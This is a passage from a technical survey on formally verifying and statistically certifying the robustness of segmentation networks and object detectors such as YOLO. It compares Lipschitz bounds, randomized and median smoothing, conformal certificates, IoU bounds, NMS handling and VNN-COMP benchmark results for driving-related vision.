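| ℓ2 radius | Method | Runs per image | Certified accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Lipschitz | 1 | 81.8% | 0.1 s |
| 0.10 | SegCertify | 60 | 53.5% | 59.8 s |
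| 0.10 | SegCertify | 80 | 83.1% | 62.1 s |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz | 1 | 77.3% | 0.1 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 60 | 38.9% | 60.3 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 120 | 84.8% | 63.3 s |

The poor results with 60 runs come partly from the correction for multiple testing. At σ = 0.2, a radius of 0.17 requires a vote threshold of 0.80, and a pixel needs 95 unanimous votes to pass. No pixel could pass with 60 runs, so the best remaining choice was σ = 0.4, which makes the images much harder to label.

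The Lipschitz network's claimed speed advantage of about 600 times is due more to how SegCertify is implemented than to smoothing itself. At radius 0.17, doubling the network runs from 60 to 120 added only three seconds, so the 120 runs take roughly 6 of the 63 seconds. Most of the rest probably goes into computing a p-value for each of a million pixels. But a p-value depends only on the vote count, which has 121 possible values, so a lookup table could replace the calculation. Smoothing would then be perhaps 60 times slower than the Lipschitz network, which is still far too slow for a moving car. The Lipschitz network's certificate in 0.1 seconds is a real advance.

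Restricting the layers lowers accuracy. When trained for accuracy alone, the Lipschitz network classified 92.1% of pixels correctly and had a mean IoU of 51.8, against 94.4% and 64.6 for the same design without the restriction. The Lipschitz network was still too fragile to certify at useful radii, so the certified results come from a network trained to give up some accuracy for larger margins.

The certificates are also much weaker for single classes than for whole images, as the earlier 3.8% IoU for "person" shows. On medical images of polyps, at radius 0.1, the certificate guaranteed only that the network would miss at most 61% of the polyp pixels.

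Some of this apparent fragility comes from a loose Lipschitz bound, but certifying the robustness it misses takes a lot of computation. On a dataset of cats and dogs, accuracy under the best of three attacks was higher than the certified accuracy, and the gap grew with the radius. In another test on those images, smoothing needed more than 1,000 runs to give a better certificate than the Lipschitz bound for the same network.

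### Conformal bounds

Conformal inference uses the ranks of earlier samples to draw conclusions about a new one. For segmentation, it starts with one photograph, a perturbation set X around it, and a probability distribution W over X that the user chooses. The method draws m images from W, runs the network on each, and gives each image one score, such as the largest deviation of any class score from its typical value. It then sorts the m scores and uses the one at rank ℓ as a limit.

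The guarantee combines a *coverage* and a *confidence*. Coverage is the minimum probability that the score of a further image from W stays below the limit. Confidence is the probability, over the random draw of the m images, that the limit achieves this coverage. Tumlin and colleagues use 9,230 samples for a coverage and a confidence of 99.9% each, which is consistent with setting the limit at the second-highest score. That limit is too low only if at most one of the 9,230 draws lands in the top 0.1% of the distribution, which has a probability of just under 0.001.

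Since each image has a single score, the guarantee covers all its pixels together and needs no correction for two million tests. The number of samples doesn't depend on the size of the network. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks*, give an example with 200,000 samples and a limit at rank 199,998, which gives coverage above 99.99% with confidence above 99.9999%. If one run takes 0.1 seconds, running all the samples for one photograph takes about five and a half hours.

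A limit on the largest deviation gives each class score a separate range, which is usually too wide to determine the labels. Hashemi and colleagues therefore train a small ReLU network to imitate the large one on images from X. They compute the small network's outputs with star sets, as a sound verifier would, and use conformal inference only to bound the difference between the two networks. Enlarging the star-set result by this bound gives a set that contains the large network's output with the stated coverage. The method works only if the small network imitates the large one well, and it runs out of memory when too many pixels can change.

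*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, from largely the same group, replaces the small network with a "clipping block". The block encloses a sample of the large network's outputs in a convex shape and moves any output outside the shape back into it. Conformal inference then bounds how far outputs lie from their clipped versions. The clipping block needs no training, so changes can affect the whole image and be measured in any ℓp norm. The experiments include two street-scene datasets, Cityscapes and CamVid, and two medical-image datasets.

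Both methods describe the allowed changes as adversarial, but the probability refers to images drawn from W, and an attacker doesn't draw from W.

For example, suppose 10,000 pixel values can each change by up to ε, and the margin of a pedestrian pixel is 1,000ε plus the sum of the changes. If the changes are random and independent, they mostly cancel. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of a negative margin is below 10⁻²¹, so 200,000 samples will almost certainly show a large positive margin, and the method will report the pixel as robust. But an attacker can change the label by lowering every value by 0.11ε, which brings the margin down to −100ε. Sampling only the extreme values, +ε and −ε, doesn't help, because random signs mostly cancel too.

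Drawing more samples does not solve this problem, because counterexamples can be too rare for any feasible number of draws to find one. Even for sensor noise, the guarantee is useful only if W resembles the real noise.

Other conformal methods take the probability over photographs. *Model-Agnostic Uncertainty-Aware Semantic Segmentation with Conformal Risk Guarantees for Scene Understanding*, published in 2026, uses a network's class probabilities on a calibration set to control its errors on new scenes. Unlike the other approaches, this addresses how the network will do on the next photograph, but only if that photograph comes from the same source as the calibration set. It doesn't provide a guarantee for all the changed versions of one image.

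### The four guarantees side by side

In the table, X is the perturbation set around one photograph, and the times come from different computers.

| Approach | Network it applies to | What it guarantees | Role of chance | Can a guaranteed label still change in X? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star sets | The original | Proved pixels keep their label on every image in X | None | No | M2NIST digits, 64 × 84 pixels |
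| Randomized smoothing | A vote over noisy copies | Certified pixels keep their majority label on every image in an ℓ2 ball | At most a 0.001 probability, over the noise, that any certificate in the image is false | Only if a certificate is false, though the vote may abstain | Cityscapes, 1024 × 2048 pixels, 93 s |
| Lipschitz bound | A network built from restricted layers | At most a computed number of pixels become wrong on any image in an ℓ2 ball | None | Yes, but only up to that number | Cityscapes, 1024 × 1024 pixels, 0.1 s |
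| Conformal bound | The original | All pixels reported robust keep their label on, for example, 99.9% of images drawn from W | Both in the calibration samples and in the new image | Yes, and an attacker may find it easily | Cityscapes, thousands of runs per photograph |

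## What robustness means for object detection

Like a segmentation property, a detection property must specify which changes count as harmful. It must also specify which stage of the detector it refers to, because the last step, non-maximum suppression (NMS), is usually a sorting procedure and not a layer of the network.

### From photograph to list of boxes

The YOLO family of detectors ("you only look once") proposes all its boxes in a single pass. Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, describe how versions for images of 640 × 640 pixels work:

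1. **Grid.** The network divides the image into cells at three scales: 80 × 80, 40 × 40 and 20 × 20.
2. **Candidates.** Each cell proposes three boxes, which makes 25,200 candidates. Each candidate has a centre, a width, a height, a confidence score and a probability for each of 80 classes. The network therefore has about 2.1 million outputs.
3. **Threshold.** The detector discards every candidate with a confidence below 0.25.
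4. **NMS.** The detector goes through the remaining candidates from the highest confidence down. It keeps a box unless its IoU with an already kept box of the same class is 0.45 or more.

Detectors differ in which score they compare with the threshold, so a benchmark has to specify which one it uses. According to *3D Invisible Cloak* (2020), YOLOv2 multiplies the confidence by the highest class probability before applying the threshold. A candidate with a confidence of 0.5 and a class probability of 0.4 passes the rule above, but its product of 0.2 would fail a threshold of 0.25.

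NMS assumes that strongly overlapping boxes probably show the same object, as *FeatureNMS* (2020) explains. Suppose two pedestrians stand close together, one between 0 and 10 on the horizontal axis and the other between 6 and 16. The network proposes three boxes of equal height:

| Candidate | Horizontal extent | Confidence, original image | Confidence, altered image |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 10 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
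| B | 3 to 13 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| C | 6 to 16 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

B has an IoU of 7/13 = 0.54 with both A and C, while A and C have an IoU of 4/16 = 0.25 with each other. On the original image, NMS keeps A, discards B and keeps C. On the altered image, B ranks first and NMS discards both A and C, leaving one box for two people. C is discarded even though its position and score did not change.

A property can refer to the candidates or to the final list. Candidates are much easier for a verifier to handle because their number is fixed and they come straight from the network. But here, even with a correct proof that A and C both stay above the threshold, the detector would still report only one box.

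NMS only removes boxes, so whether a result about the candidates also holds for the whole detector depends on the property. If no candidate on a pedestrian passes the threshold, the final list cannot contain a box on that pedestrian, so a counterexample for missed detections at the candidate stage is also a counterexample for the whole detector. A proof that some candidate always passes does not guarantee a detection, because NMS may remove that candidate. For false alarms, a proof that no misplaced candidate ever passes the threshold does hold for the whole detector, but a counterexample may not, because NMS may remove the misplaced candidate.

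### What to require of the boxes

Let D(x) be the final list for input x and G the set of reference boxes, one for each real object. Each condition in the table must hold for every x in the perturbation set X.

| Property | Condition | A failure it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Object found | Some box in D(x) has an IoU of at least τ with the reference box g | The pedestrian becomes a "traffic light" |
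| Class kept | Some box in D(x) has the class of g and an IoU of at least τ with g | Ten false boxes appear elsewhere |
| Box placed precisely | The same, with a higher τ | The same |
| No spurious object | Every box in D(x) has an IoU of at least τ with some box in G | The list is empty |
| Stable count | D(x) has as many boxes as G | One pedestrian vanishes and a false one appears |

The IoU threshold τ determines when an object counts as found. *You Only Look Once* (2015), the original YOLO paper, counts a detection as correct if it has the right class and an IoU above 0.5, as a localization error if the class is right but the IoU is between 0.1 and 0.5, and as a detection of background if the IoU is below 0.1. YOLO made more localization errors than all other errors combined. A property with τ = 0.5 treats a localization error the same as a pedestrian the detector missed completely. For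 emergency braking, it would make sense to have one instance with a low τ to check that an object is found and another with a higher τ to check that it is placed precisely.

Definitions that seem natural can also reject correct outputs. Liu and colleagues define class misidentification as a final box that has an IoU of at least τ with a reference box of another class. If a bicycle's reference box covers the lower 60% of its rider's box, the two boxes have an IoU of 0.6, so at τ = 0.5 a detector that finds both perfectly is counted as misidentifying them. Requiring a correctly labelled box for each object avoids this problem.

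### Why "at least one box" is hard to bound

For a classifier, the verifier can bound the margin against each rival class separately. An object, by contrast, vanishes only if all its candidates fail on the same input, so the verifier has to bound the best candidate:

min over x ∈ X of max over i of s_i(x)

Here s_i(x) is positive when candidate i has enough confidence, the right class and enough overlap with the object.

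Suppose two candidates cover the same pedestrian, and their confidence depends on one input x between −1 and 1:

- c₁ = 0.5 + 0.4x
- c₂ = 0.5 − 0.4x

Each score falls to 0.1 somewhere in the range, below the threshold of 0.25. But the larger of the two is never below 0.5, so the detector always has a confident candidate. As with the two pixel margins in the segmentation example, bounding each score separately cannot prove this. We can prove it by splitting the range at x = 0, or by using the fact that the larger of two numbers is at least their average, which here is 0.5 for every x.

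The property file is also awkward to write because it must list every combination of failures that makes the object vanish. Each candidate can fail through low confidence, a wrong class or poor overlap, so ten candidates give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, even if each kind of failure takes only one condition. Extra network layers can instead compute the smallest of each candidate's confidence, class and overlap margins, then take the largest of these values across candidates. The file then needs only one condition on one output, but the verifier still has to bound the maximum.

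NMS can make the output change abruptly. If A's confidence in the example falls from 0.81 to 0.79, the left edge of the highest-scoring box jumps from 0 to 3. Linear bounds have to cover both values, however small the range of confidence is. The result also depends on the order of the scores, and ten candidates with overlapping score ranges can be ordered in up to 3.6 million ways. Bound propagation also needs a fixed set of outputs, but the number of boxes NMS returns varies.

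One option is to replace NMS in the detector. Gilg, Teepe and colleagues (2023), in *Do We Still Need Non-Maximum Suppression?*, instead use a calibration step that lowers each box's confidence according to how likely it is to be a duplicate. No box then removes another outright, but the adjustment still depends on how boxes overlap, so a verifier would have to bound those overlaps.

### How published definitions deal with this

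*Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks for Object Detection* (Elboher, Raviv and colleagues, 2024) defines properties for any number of objects. Robustness to misdetection, for example, requires that every reference box has an IoU above τ with some predicted box, and that there are at least as many predictions as reference boxes. The paper verifies only the case of one object and one prediction, because it does not formalise the post-processing.

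This simplification removes most of the difficulty described above. A network that always returns exactly one box has no threshold and no NMS, so an object can be misplaced or misclassified but never missing from the output. Missed objects and false alarms become the same failure. The verifier can also check overlap and class in two separate runs, since both conditions concern the same box. With several boxes, that would be unsound because one box might have the right position and another the right class, while no box has both.

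*Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) requires the IoU between the highest-confidence candidate and the reference box to stay above a threshold. Its theorem assumes that the same candidate has the highest confidence for every input in X. This is trivially true of the networks the paper tests, which output a single box. For a detector with many candidates, the verifier would have to prove this assumption or check every candidate that could have the highest confidence.

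Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *COMMIT*, set two goals for a car that uses a camera and a laser scanner to detect the vehicle in front. The detector must report the vehicle with a confidence above a threshold, usually 0.8, and the predicted three-dimensional box must keep a minimum IoU, measured by volume, with the true one. They select only the most confident vehicle box, which reduces a list of variable length to one confidence score and seven numbers for the box. This suits a scene with one important vehicle better than a crossing full of pedestrians. The changes they consider rotate the vehicle or move it further away, so the reference box has to move with it. Cohen and colleagues can keep their reference box fixed because they consider changes in noise, brightness and contrast, which do not move the runway.

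Liu and colleagues include NMS itself. They start with a range for every candidate's position and scores, and look for a candidate i that meets two conditions:

- Everywhere within the ranges, i has the right class, passes the confidence threshold and has an IoU of at least τ with the object.
- Any box that could suppress i also has an IoU of at least τ with the object.

If such a candidate i exists, the object is always found, because NMS keeps either i or a box that suppressed i, and that box is also well placed. The verifier therefore doesn't have to check every possible ordering of the scores.

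In the pedestrian example, B may suppress A, but B has an IoU of 0.54 with A's pedestrian. The argument therefore proves that the detector finds this pedestrian at τ = 0.5. It cannot prove this at τ = 0.7, where the altered image is a counterexample.

The argument can also fail to prove a property that is true. It requires a single candidate that works for the whole perturbation set, so it would fail for the two candidates with confidence 0.5 ± 0.4x. It also counts every possible suppressor, including boxes that NMS would always remove first. The reasoning about NMS is a proof for the given ranges, but Liu and colleagues estimate those ranges by sampling for full-size YOLO networks, so the overall result for those networks is a statistical certificate.

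### Bounding the overlap of an uncertain box

All these definitions need a lower bound on the IoU of a box whose edges are known only as ranges. Cohen and colleagues compare two ways to compute this bound from the ranges that an ordinary verifier provides. They call their method IBP IoU, also known as VerifIoU.

If a true box runs from 0 to 10 on both axes and each predicted edge may be off by up to 1, the predicted left and bottom edges lie in [−1, 1], and the predicted right and top edges lie in [9, 11].

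The simpler approach bounds each arithmetic operation in turn:

- The predicted box is between 8 and 12 wide and equally tall, so its area lies in [64, 144].
- The intersection with the true box is between 8 and 10 wide and equally tall, so its area lies in [64, 100].
- The union is the sum of the two boxes' areas minus the intersection, so it is at most 100 + 144 − 64 = 180.
- The IoU is therefore at least 64/180 ≈ 0.36.

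This bound combines two boxes that cannot occur together. The predicted box has an area of 144 only if every edge moves outwards, but then it contains the whole true box and the intersection is 100, not 64. The upper bound is even less useful, because it is 100/64 = 1.56 and IoU cannot exceed 1.

The better approach treats the IoU as a single function of the four edges. If one edge moves and the others stay fixed, the IoU rises until the edge reaches its true position and falls after that. Its lowest value is therefore at one end of the edge's range. The same holds for each of the other edges, so the minimum over all four ranges occurs at one of their 2⁴ = 16 combinations of end points. (If the ranges allow the left edge to pass the right one, the box can collapse and the minimum is 0.)

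Symmetry reduces the 16 combinations to six different cases:

| Horizontal edges | Vertical edges | Intersection | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both inwards | Both inwards | 64 | 100 | 0.64 |
| Both inwards | Shifted the same way | 72 | 108 | 0.67 |
| Shifted the same way | Shifted the same way | 81 | 119 | 0.68 |
| Both inwards | Both outwards | 80 | 116 | 0.69 |
| Shifted the same way | Both outwards | 90 | 130 | 0.69 |
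| Both outwards | Both outwards | 100 | 144 | 0.69 |

The exact minimum is 0.64, which occurs when the box shrinks on all sides. With a threshold of 0.5, the exact minimum proves the property, but the bound of 0.36 does not. Computing it adds negligible time compared with bounding the network's outputs.

The minimum is exact for the four ranges, but not necessarily for the network. If the changes in X can only shift the whole box sideways by up to 1, the true minimum is 90/110 = 0.82. Separate ranges for the edges leave out the fact that the edges move together, just as separate ranges for pixel scores in segmentation leave out how the scores are related.

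Elboher and colleagues keep the connection by adding the IoU calculation to the network. They avoid division, which many verifiers do not support, by using the equivalent condition

intersection − τ · union > 0

Dropping the division does not by itself tighten the bound. With τ = 0.5 and the ranges above, separate bounds give 64 − 0.5 × 180 = −26, although the true minimum is 64 − 0.5 × 100 = 14. The benefit comes from linear bounds and branch and bound, which can track the edges from the network into the extra layers. The condition, which Elboher and colleagues call linear, is linear only in the two areas. Each area is a product of two uncertain lengths, so the verifier also needs good bounds for multiplication.

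Verifying non-maximum suppression (NMS) requires bounds on the intersection over union (IoU) of two predicted boxes whose edges are both uncertain. Liu and colleagues compute these with a general optimisation solver, which tests whether intersection − τ · union can be negative and narrows down τ by repeatedly halving its range. To show that one box cannot suppress another, they need an upper bound on the IoU, and the maximum need not occur at the ends of the edges' ranges.

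### Merged pedestrians, wrong boxes and distant objects

In the first example, whether the lost detection counts as a failure depends on how the property is worded. Only box B remains after the change, and its IoU with each of the two pedestrians is 0.54, so both count as found at τ = 0.5. Elboher and colleagues require at least as many predictions as objects, which catches the failure because there is only one box for two people. But if a false box also appears on an empty pavement, the count is back to two and the property holds again. A safer definition requires a different box for each object.

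Such mergers also happen outside constructed examples. In *Robust Onion* (2026), a detector groups several objects into one detection as the image becomes more pixelated. If the pedestrians stood closer together, at 0 to 10 and 3 to 13, NMS would remove one of two perfect boxes even on the original photograph. Raising the NMS threshold would keep both boxes but let through more duplicates. *Learning non-maximum suppression* (Hosang, Benenson and Schiele, 2017) attributes this trade-off to the fixed threshold. A benchmark should leave out photographs on which NMS removes a perfect box, because no change to the network's weights could make the property true without making the boxes worse.

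For braking, the number of pedestrians may matter less than the space they occupy. *Safety-Aware Hardening of 3D Object Detection Neural Network Systems* (2020) proposes replacing NMS near the vehicle with non-max-inclusion, which returns a box that encloses all the overlapping candidates. On the altered image, that box runs from 0 to 16 and covers both people, while B leaves out part of each. The output is still a single box, so it would fail a property that requires two, even though it is safe for braking.

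A detector's box can be stable under changes to the image and still be wrong. Suppose a pedestrian spans 0 to 10 and the detector's box spans 5 to 15 on the original photograph, an IoU of only 0.33. If the box can shift by at most 0.5, its IoU with the original prediction stays above 0.9. A robustness property that uses the detector's own box as the reference therefore holds, even though the box never fits the pedestrian.

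If the reference is the annotated box and the detector's box on the unaltered image already falls below the IoU threshold τ, that image is itself a counterexample, but it is not evidence of poor robustness. This probably affects some published results. The traffic-sign detector of Elboher and colleagues has a mean IoU of 0.73 on unaltered images. At ε = 0.0001, their verifier proved all 100 properties with τ = 0.5 but only 55 with τ = 0.7. A change that small is unlikely to move many boxes, so most of the other 45 were probably close to or below the threshold on the unaltered images.

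Stability and initial accuracy can be combined, because 1 − IoU obeys the triangle inequality. If b₀ is the predicted box on the original image and b the one on an altered image, then

IoU(b, g) ≥ IoU(b, b₀) + IoU(b₀, g) − 1

If a box has an IoU of 0.8 with the pedestrian, and the box still has an IoU of at least 0.9 with its original position after it moves, then its IoU with the pedestrian is still at least 0.7.

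Distant objects are difficult because the same shift in pixels lowers IoU more for a small box than for a large one. If a box of width w shifts sideways by s pixels, its IoU with the original position is (w − s)/(w + s). A two-pixel shift gives an IoU of 0.96 for a nearby pedestrian 100 pixels wide, but only 0.43 for a distant one 5 pixels wide. To tolerate this shift, an object must be at least 6 pixels wide at τ = 0.5 and 12 at τ = 0.7. Cohen and colleagues also found their runway detector least stable when the aircraft was far away. They do not settle at what distance a detector should have to be stable, or with what threshold.

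A tolerance in pixels would treat near and distant objects more evenly. The property could require each edge to stay within two pixels of its true position, or within a larger margin for large boxes. One extra linear layer can compute the edges from the centre, width and height. The property then needs only an upper and a lower limit for each edge, which even the first version of VNN-LIB can express. Such a tolerance can be translated back into IoU, as in the worked example. For a box 10 pixels wide and tall, keeping each edge within one pixel of its true position guarantees an IoU of at least 0.64.

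## Proofs and statistical certificates for object detectors

Proofs for object detectors so far cover only small networks. For detectors of the size used in cars, researchers have counterexamples and statistical certificates, and some of those certificates apply only to a modified version of the detector.

### The competition benchmarks

The table gives the combined results of all verifiers in VNN-COMP 2026, as Ladner and colleagues report them. It includes the undocumented Collins Aerospace benchmark, whose network is probably an object detector.

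| Benchmark | Inputs that vary | Instances | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yolo_2023 | 8,112 | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| cctsdb_yolo_2023 | 2 | 39 | 11 | 28 | 0 |
| collins_aerospace_benchmark | 1.2 million | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The α,β-CROWN team built the Yolo network by replacing the backbone of YOLOv2, which extracts image features, with a much smaller one. The network divides a 52 × 52 pixel image into a 13 × 13 grid and proposes five boxes per cell, giving 845 candidates, compared with 25,200 in a full-size YOLO. The team trained it on attacked images and added an ℓ1 penalty to the training objective, both of which tend to make a network easier to verify.

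An instance is verified if at least one box still predicts the same object, with a confidence above a preset threshold, for every allowed change to the image. The published description mentions no minimum overlap with the object's true position.

α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 instances, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT 64 each, and PyRAT 50. NNV, the star-set verifier from Vanderbilt University, also entered but settled none. SuperSimple, the baseline that never splits, proved eight. It ran without a graphics processor and took about two minutes per proof, so its low score may be due as much to slow hardware as to loose bounds.

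α,β-CROWN usually needed only about 2.2 seconds. The two instances that it alone proved took 5.6 and 6.6 seconds, but it left six others open with about five minutes for each. With so large a gap, a somewhat longer time limit would probably not settle them. They need tighter bounds, or they are false and the attacks missed the counterexamples.

The property covers the network's raw candidates, but here a proof partly carries over to the list left after NMS. NMS removes a box only when a higher-scoring box of the same class overlaps it, so a pedestrian candidate that is always confident guarantees a pedestrian box in the final list. However, that box may be one that replaced the candidate. At the usual overlap threshold of 0.45, a replacement of the same size can lie up to 38% of its width to one side, far enough to belong to a neighbouring pedestrian.

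The main limitation for driving is the image size. Shrinking a street photograph from 1024 pixels wide to 52 reduces a pedestrian 100 pixels wide to about five pixels, and one 20 pixels wide to about one. The 66 proofs show that verifiers can handle a detector's output format, which contains many candidates, any one of which may satisfy the property. They provide almost no evidence about distant pedestrians, who are barely visible in images this small.

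### Two inputs and 1.2 million inputs

The second benchmark is named after CCTSDB, a collection of Chinese road photographs with annotated traffic signs. The benchmark's two networks have about 100,000 parameters, and only two input values vary. These values may be the horizontal and vertical position of a patch, but this is uncertain because the organisers have not received a description. Luo and colleagues proposed patch-level changes for detection in 2023, the year in the benchmark's name. A book chapter from the same group, Luo, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks*, also covers detection for driving.

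α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT and NNV each settled all 39 instances. With two inputs, this is not surprising, because a verifier can cut the square of possible values into small pieces and bound each one. If the inputs are indeed a position in whole pixels, one could even run the network on every position without a verifier.

If that reading is right, the 28 refuted instances show that a patch can break this detector's output through its position alone. The 11 proofs would be much weaker than they sound, because they would cover only one fixed pattern in a range of positions, while someone who designs a sticker to hide a sign can also choose the pattern.

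The size of the Collins Aerospace network fits YOLOv5n, the smallest version of YOLOv5. Its operations include squaring, which YOLOv5 uses to compute the width and height of each box. The network is therefore very likely a detector, though not necessarily one for driving.

Four verifiers refuted all six instances, and NNV refuted two. Finding a counterexample is feasible at this size because an attack only has to run the network and follow its gradient, which needs little more memory than ordinary training. The results do not show how serious the failures are, since a counterexample could make an object vanish or shift a box by slightly more than the property allows. They also do not show whether any verifier could prove a true property of this network, because the benchmark does not seem to contain one.

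### Runway detectors

Outside the competition, Cohen and colleagues at Airbus and the French aerospace research centre ONERA verified a detector that finds the runway during landing. They used 40 synthetic images of Reykjavík's domestic airport in clear weather, taken between 0.33 and 1.08 nautical miles from the runway and reduced to 256 × 256 pixels. The network has three convolutional and three fully connected layers and outputs the four coordinates of a single box.

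This network is shallow, but its published layer sizes give about 918,000 ReLUs, nearly all of them in the convolutional layers. Cohen and colleagues bounded the coordinates with interval arithmetic, CROWN and a mixture of the two. They then computed the lowest possible IoU from the coordinate ranges, once with the simple method from the previous section and once with the exact one, which performed better.

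The perturbations are small:

- What they call white noise is an ℓ∞ ball with a radius of up to 0.002, or half a grey level on the usual scale of 0 to 255.
- Brightness changes by up to 0.02, or about five grey levels.
- Contrast changes by up to 10%.

Brightness and contrast each involve a single number, so they allow larger changes than noise on 196,608 separate colour values.

The true boxes cover between 70 and 706 pixels, so the same coordinate bounds can certify a near runway but not a distant one. If the verifier can only show that each edge of a square box lies within two pixels of its true position, the guaranteed IoU is 0.72 for the largest box and 0.27 for the smallest. Cohen and colleagues use a threshold of 0.5.

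This network always returns exactly one box, like the traffic-sign detector in the previous section, so its task is easier than a driving detector's. The proofs for the traffic-sign detector at ε = 0.0001 cover changes of up to one fortieth of a grey level.

### The limits of exact proofs

Liu and colleagues say that existing verification methods for detectors are limited to networks with two or three convolutional layers and two or three linear layers. They estimate that even basic bound propagation on a YOLO network with 640 × 640 pixel images may need more than 5,000 GB of memory.

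A rough calculation gives a similar figure. A linear bound has one coefficient for each of the 1,228,800 input values, which takes 4.9 MB at four bytes per coefficient. Storing one bound for each of a million units takes 4,900 GB, about 200 times the memory of the graphics card that most VNN-COMP teams chose. A verifier could compute the bounds in smaller batches, but this takes longer. Plain interval arithmetic avoids the problem because it stores only two numbers per unit, but its ranges would almost certainly be too wide to prove anything after dozens of layers.

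Many newer detectors use transformers, which add another difficulty because attention multiplies uncertain values by each other. The closest test in the 2026 competition uses two image classifiers, with two and three transformer layers, on 32 × 32 pixel images. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 instances at ε = 1/255. A transformer detector for road scenes would have far more layers and process much larger images.

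### Sampling a full-size YOLO

Liu and colleagues avoid the memory problem by sampling. Their method produces a statistical certificate for an unmodified YOLO, including NMS:

1. Draw 30,000 randomly changed versions of the photograph, run the network on each, and record the largest change in every output.
2. Draw 5,000 new versions and stretch all the recorded ranges by one common factor, just large enough to contain every new output.
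3. Apply the NMS check from the previous section to these ranges. If it succeeds, certify the object.
4. Otherwise, take a set of outputs within the ranges that would lose the object. Use further samples to estimate how close the network comes to producing it, remove the region around it that the network appears not to reach, and repeat step 3.

Step 2 determines only one number, the stretching factor, so the number of samples it needs doesn't depend on the network's 2.1 million outputs. As in conformal inference, the largest of 459 random values is, with 99% confidence, at least as large as 99% of future values. The 30,000 samples in step 1 make the ranges fit the network's behaviour more closely, but the guarantee doesn't depend on them.

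With one round of refinement and 37,000 samples, the certificate gives 98% confidence that the detector finds the object in at least 98% of randomly changed images. A 2% failure rate would still be high for a car. At 30 frames per second, the detector would lose the object about every 1.7 seconds, although usually for only one frame.

Liu and colleagues tested eight networks from YOLOv3 to YOLO11 on 100 everyday photographs with more than 520 objects. They compared the certificates with the results of a million random perturbations. For the largest YOLO11 model at ε = 1/255, they certified 94.9% of the detections that survived all the perturbations, and 98.9% of the certified detections survived them. At ε = 2/255, the figures were 85.2% and 99.4%. The certificates therefore predicted the effect of random noise well, although they missed more of the stable detections at the larger ε.

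The evidence is harder to interpret for attackers, who don't choose noise at random. The certificate includes a lower bound on the IoU between the detected box and the true one. Liu and colleagues compared this bound with the lowest IoU that a gradient attack achieved, and found average differences between 0.39 and 0.53. They treat a smaller difference as a sign of a tighter bound. But they report absolute differences, so a bound of 0.3 where the attack reaches 0.8 counts the same as a bound of 0.8 where the attack reaches 0.3. The first bound is loose. In the second case, the attack has found an image whose IoU is below the certified bound, which is possible because the certificate doesn't cover every image.

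### Median smoothing

*Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Curry and colleagues, 2020) introduced randomized smoothing for boxes to cover every small change to the photograph, including those an attacker chooses. As with segmentation, the certificate applies to a new detector that combines the original detector's outputs for many noisy copies of the photograph.

A smoothed segmentation model can label each pixel by majority vote over noisy copies of the image. Box coordinates are numbers, so a smoothed detector has to average them, and the median is more robust than the mean. If an attacker can move the left edge of a box by 1,000 pixels in a quarter of the copies, the mean shifts by 250 pixels, but the median stays within the range of the values from the other copies.

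The exact limit follows from the smoothing formula in the segmentation section, with noise σ and an ℓ2 change of at most r. Suppose the left edge is at or below some value a in a share p of the noisy copies. If p ≥ Φ(r/σ), that share stays at one half or more after the change, so the new median cannot exceed a. The same argument gives a lower limit, so

q(Φ(−r/σ)) ≤ median after the change ≤ q(Φ(r/σ))

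where q(p) is the value below which a share p of the original noisy results lies.

With σ = 0.25 and r = 0.17, the two shares are 24.8% and 75.2%. Suppose the left edge of a pedestrian's box has a median position of 300 pixels in the noisy copies, with 24.8% of the results below 297 and 75.2% below 304. No change within the radius can then move the smoothed edge outside the range 297 to 304. One can bound the other three edges the same way and then compute the lowest possible IoU as Cohen and colleagues do.

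In practice, the detector has only a finite number of copies, so it must estimate the two limits cautiously. With 1,000 copies sorted by position, using the 752nd value as the upper limit would set it too low about half the time. Using roughly the 795th value instead reduces the risk for this limit to 0.1%. A box has four edges with two limits each, so a guarantee for the whole box needs slightly wider ranges.

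The method also needs the same list of coordinates for every copy, but the number of boxes a detector returns varies. Chiang and colleagues solve this by sorting the boxes and grouping them into bins, for example by class or position. The first box in a bin then counts as one output and the second as another.

Sorting weakens the certificate when the detector misses an object in some noisy copies. Suppose a bin contains pedestrians at 100, 300 and 500 pixels, sorted from left to right. If the detector misses the first pedestrian in a copy, the one at 300 becomes the first entry. If this happens in 30% of the copies, the upper limit for the first entry jumps from about 100 to 300, because only 70% of the results are still near 100, less than the 75.2% needed. The certificate is then useless for the first pedestrian, even though the detector places the box correctly whenever it finds that pedestrian.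 Smaller bins reduce the problem, but a box near the border between two bins can switch from one to the other.

The radius is as restrictive as it was for segmentation. A perturbation of size 0.17 spread evenly over a 640 × 640 colour image changes each value by 0.04 of a grey level. Median smoothing gives a stronger guarantee within its ball than Liu and colleagues' sampling, but the detector is slower and the guarantee covers much smaller changes in most directions.

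### Patches that hide objects

A printed patch exceeds any such radius. It can hide a pedestrian without touching them, because a detector's output at one position also depends on the surrounding parts of the image.

ObjectSeeker, a defence developed at Princeton University, runs an ordinary detector on partly blanked copies of the image. It draws several vertical and horizontal lines across the image and makes two copies for each line, each with a different side of the line blanked out. It then adds any new objects found in these copies to the detector's original output.

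In a photograph 1,000 pixels wide with vertical lines every 100 pixels, suppose a pedestrian spans pixels 600 to 660 and an attacker's patch spans pixels 540 to 590. The copy that blanks out everything left of the line at 600 contains the whole pedestrian and no part of the patch, so it stays the same whatever the attacker prints on the patch. If the detector finds the pedestrian in this copy of the clean photograph, it will also find the pedestrian in this copy during the attack.

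The pedestrian is certified if such a copy exists for every possible patch position. Like the masked-copy proofs for segmentation, this proof is deterministic and works for full-size networks. With nine vertical and nine horizontal lines, the method needs 36 extra runs per image, far fewer than smoothing.

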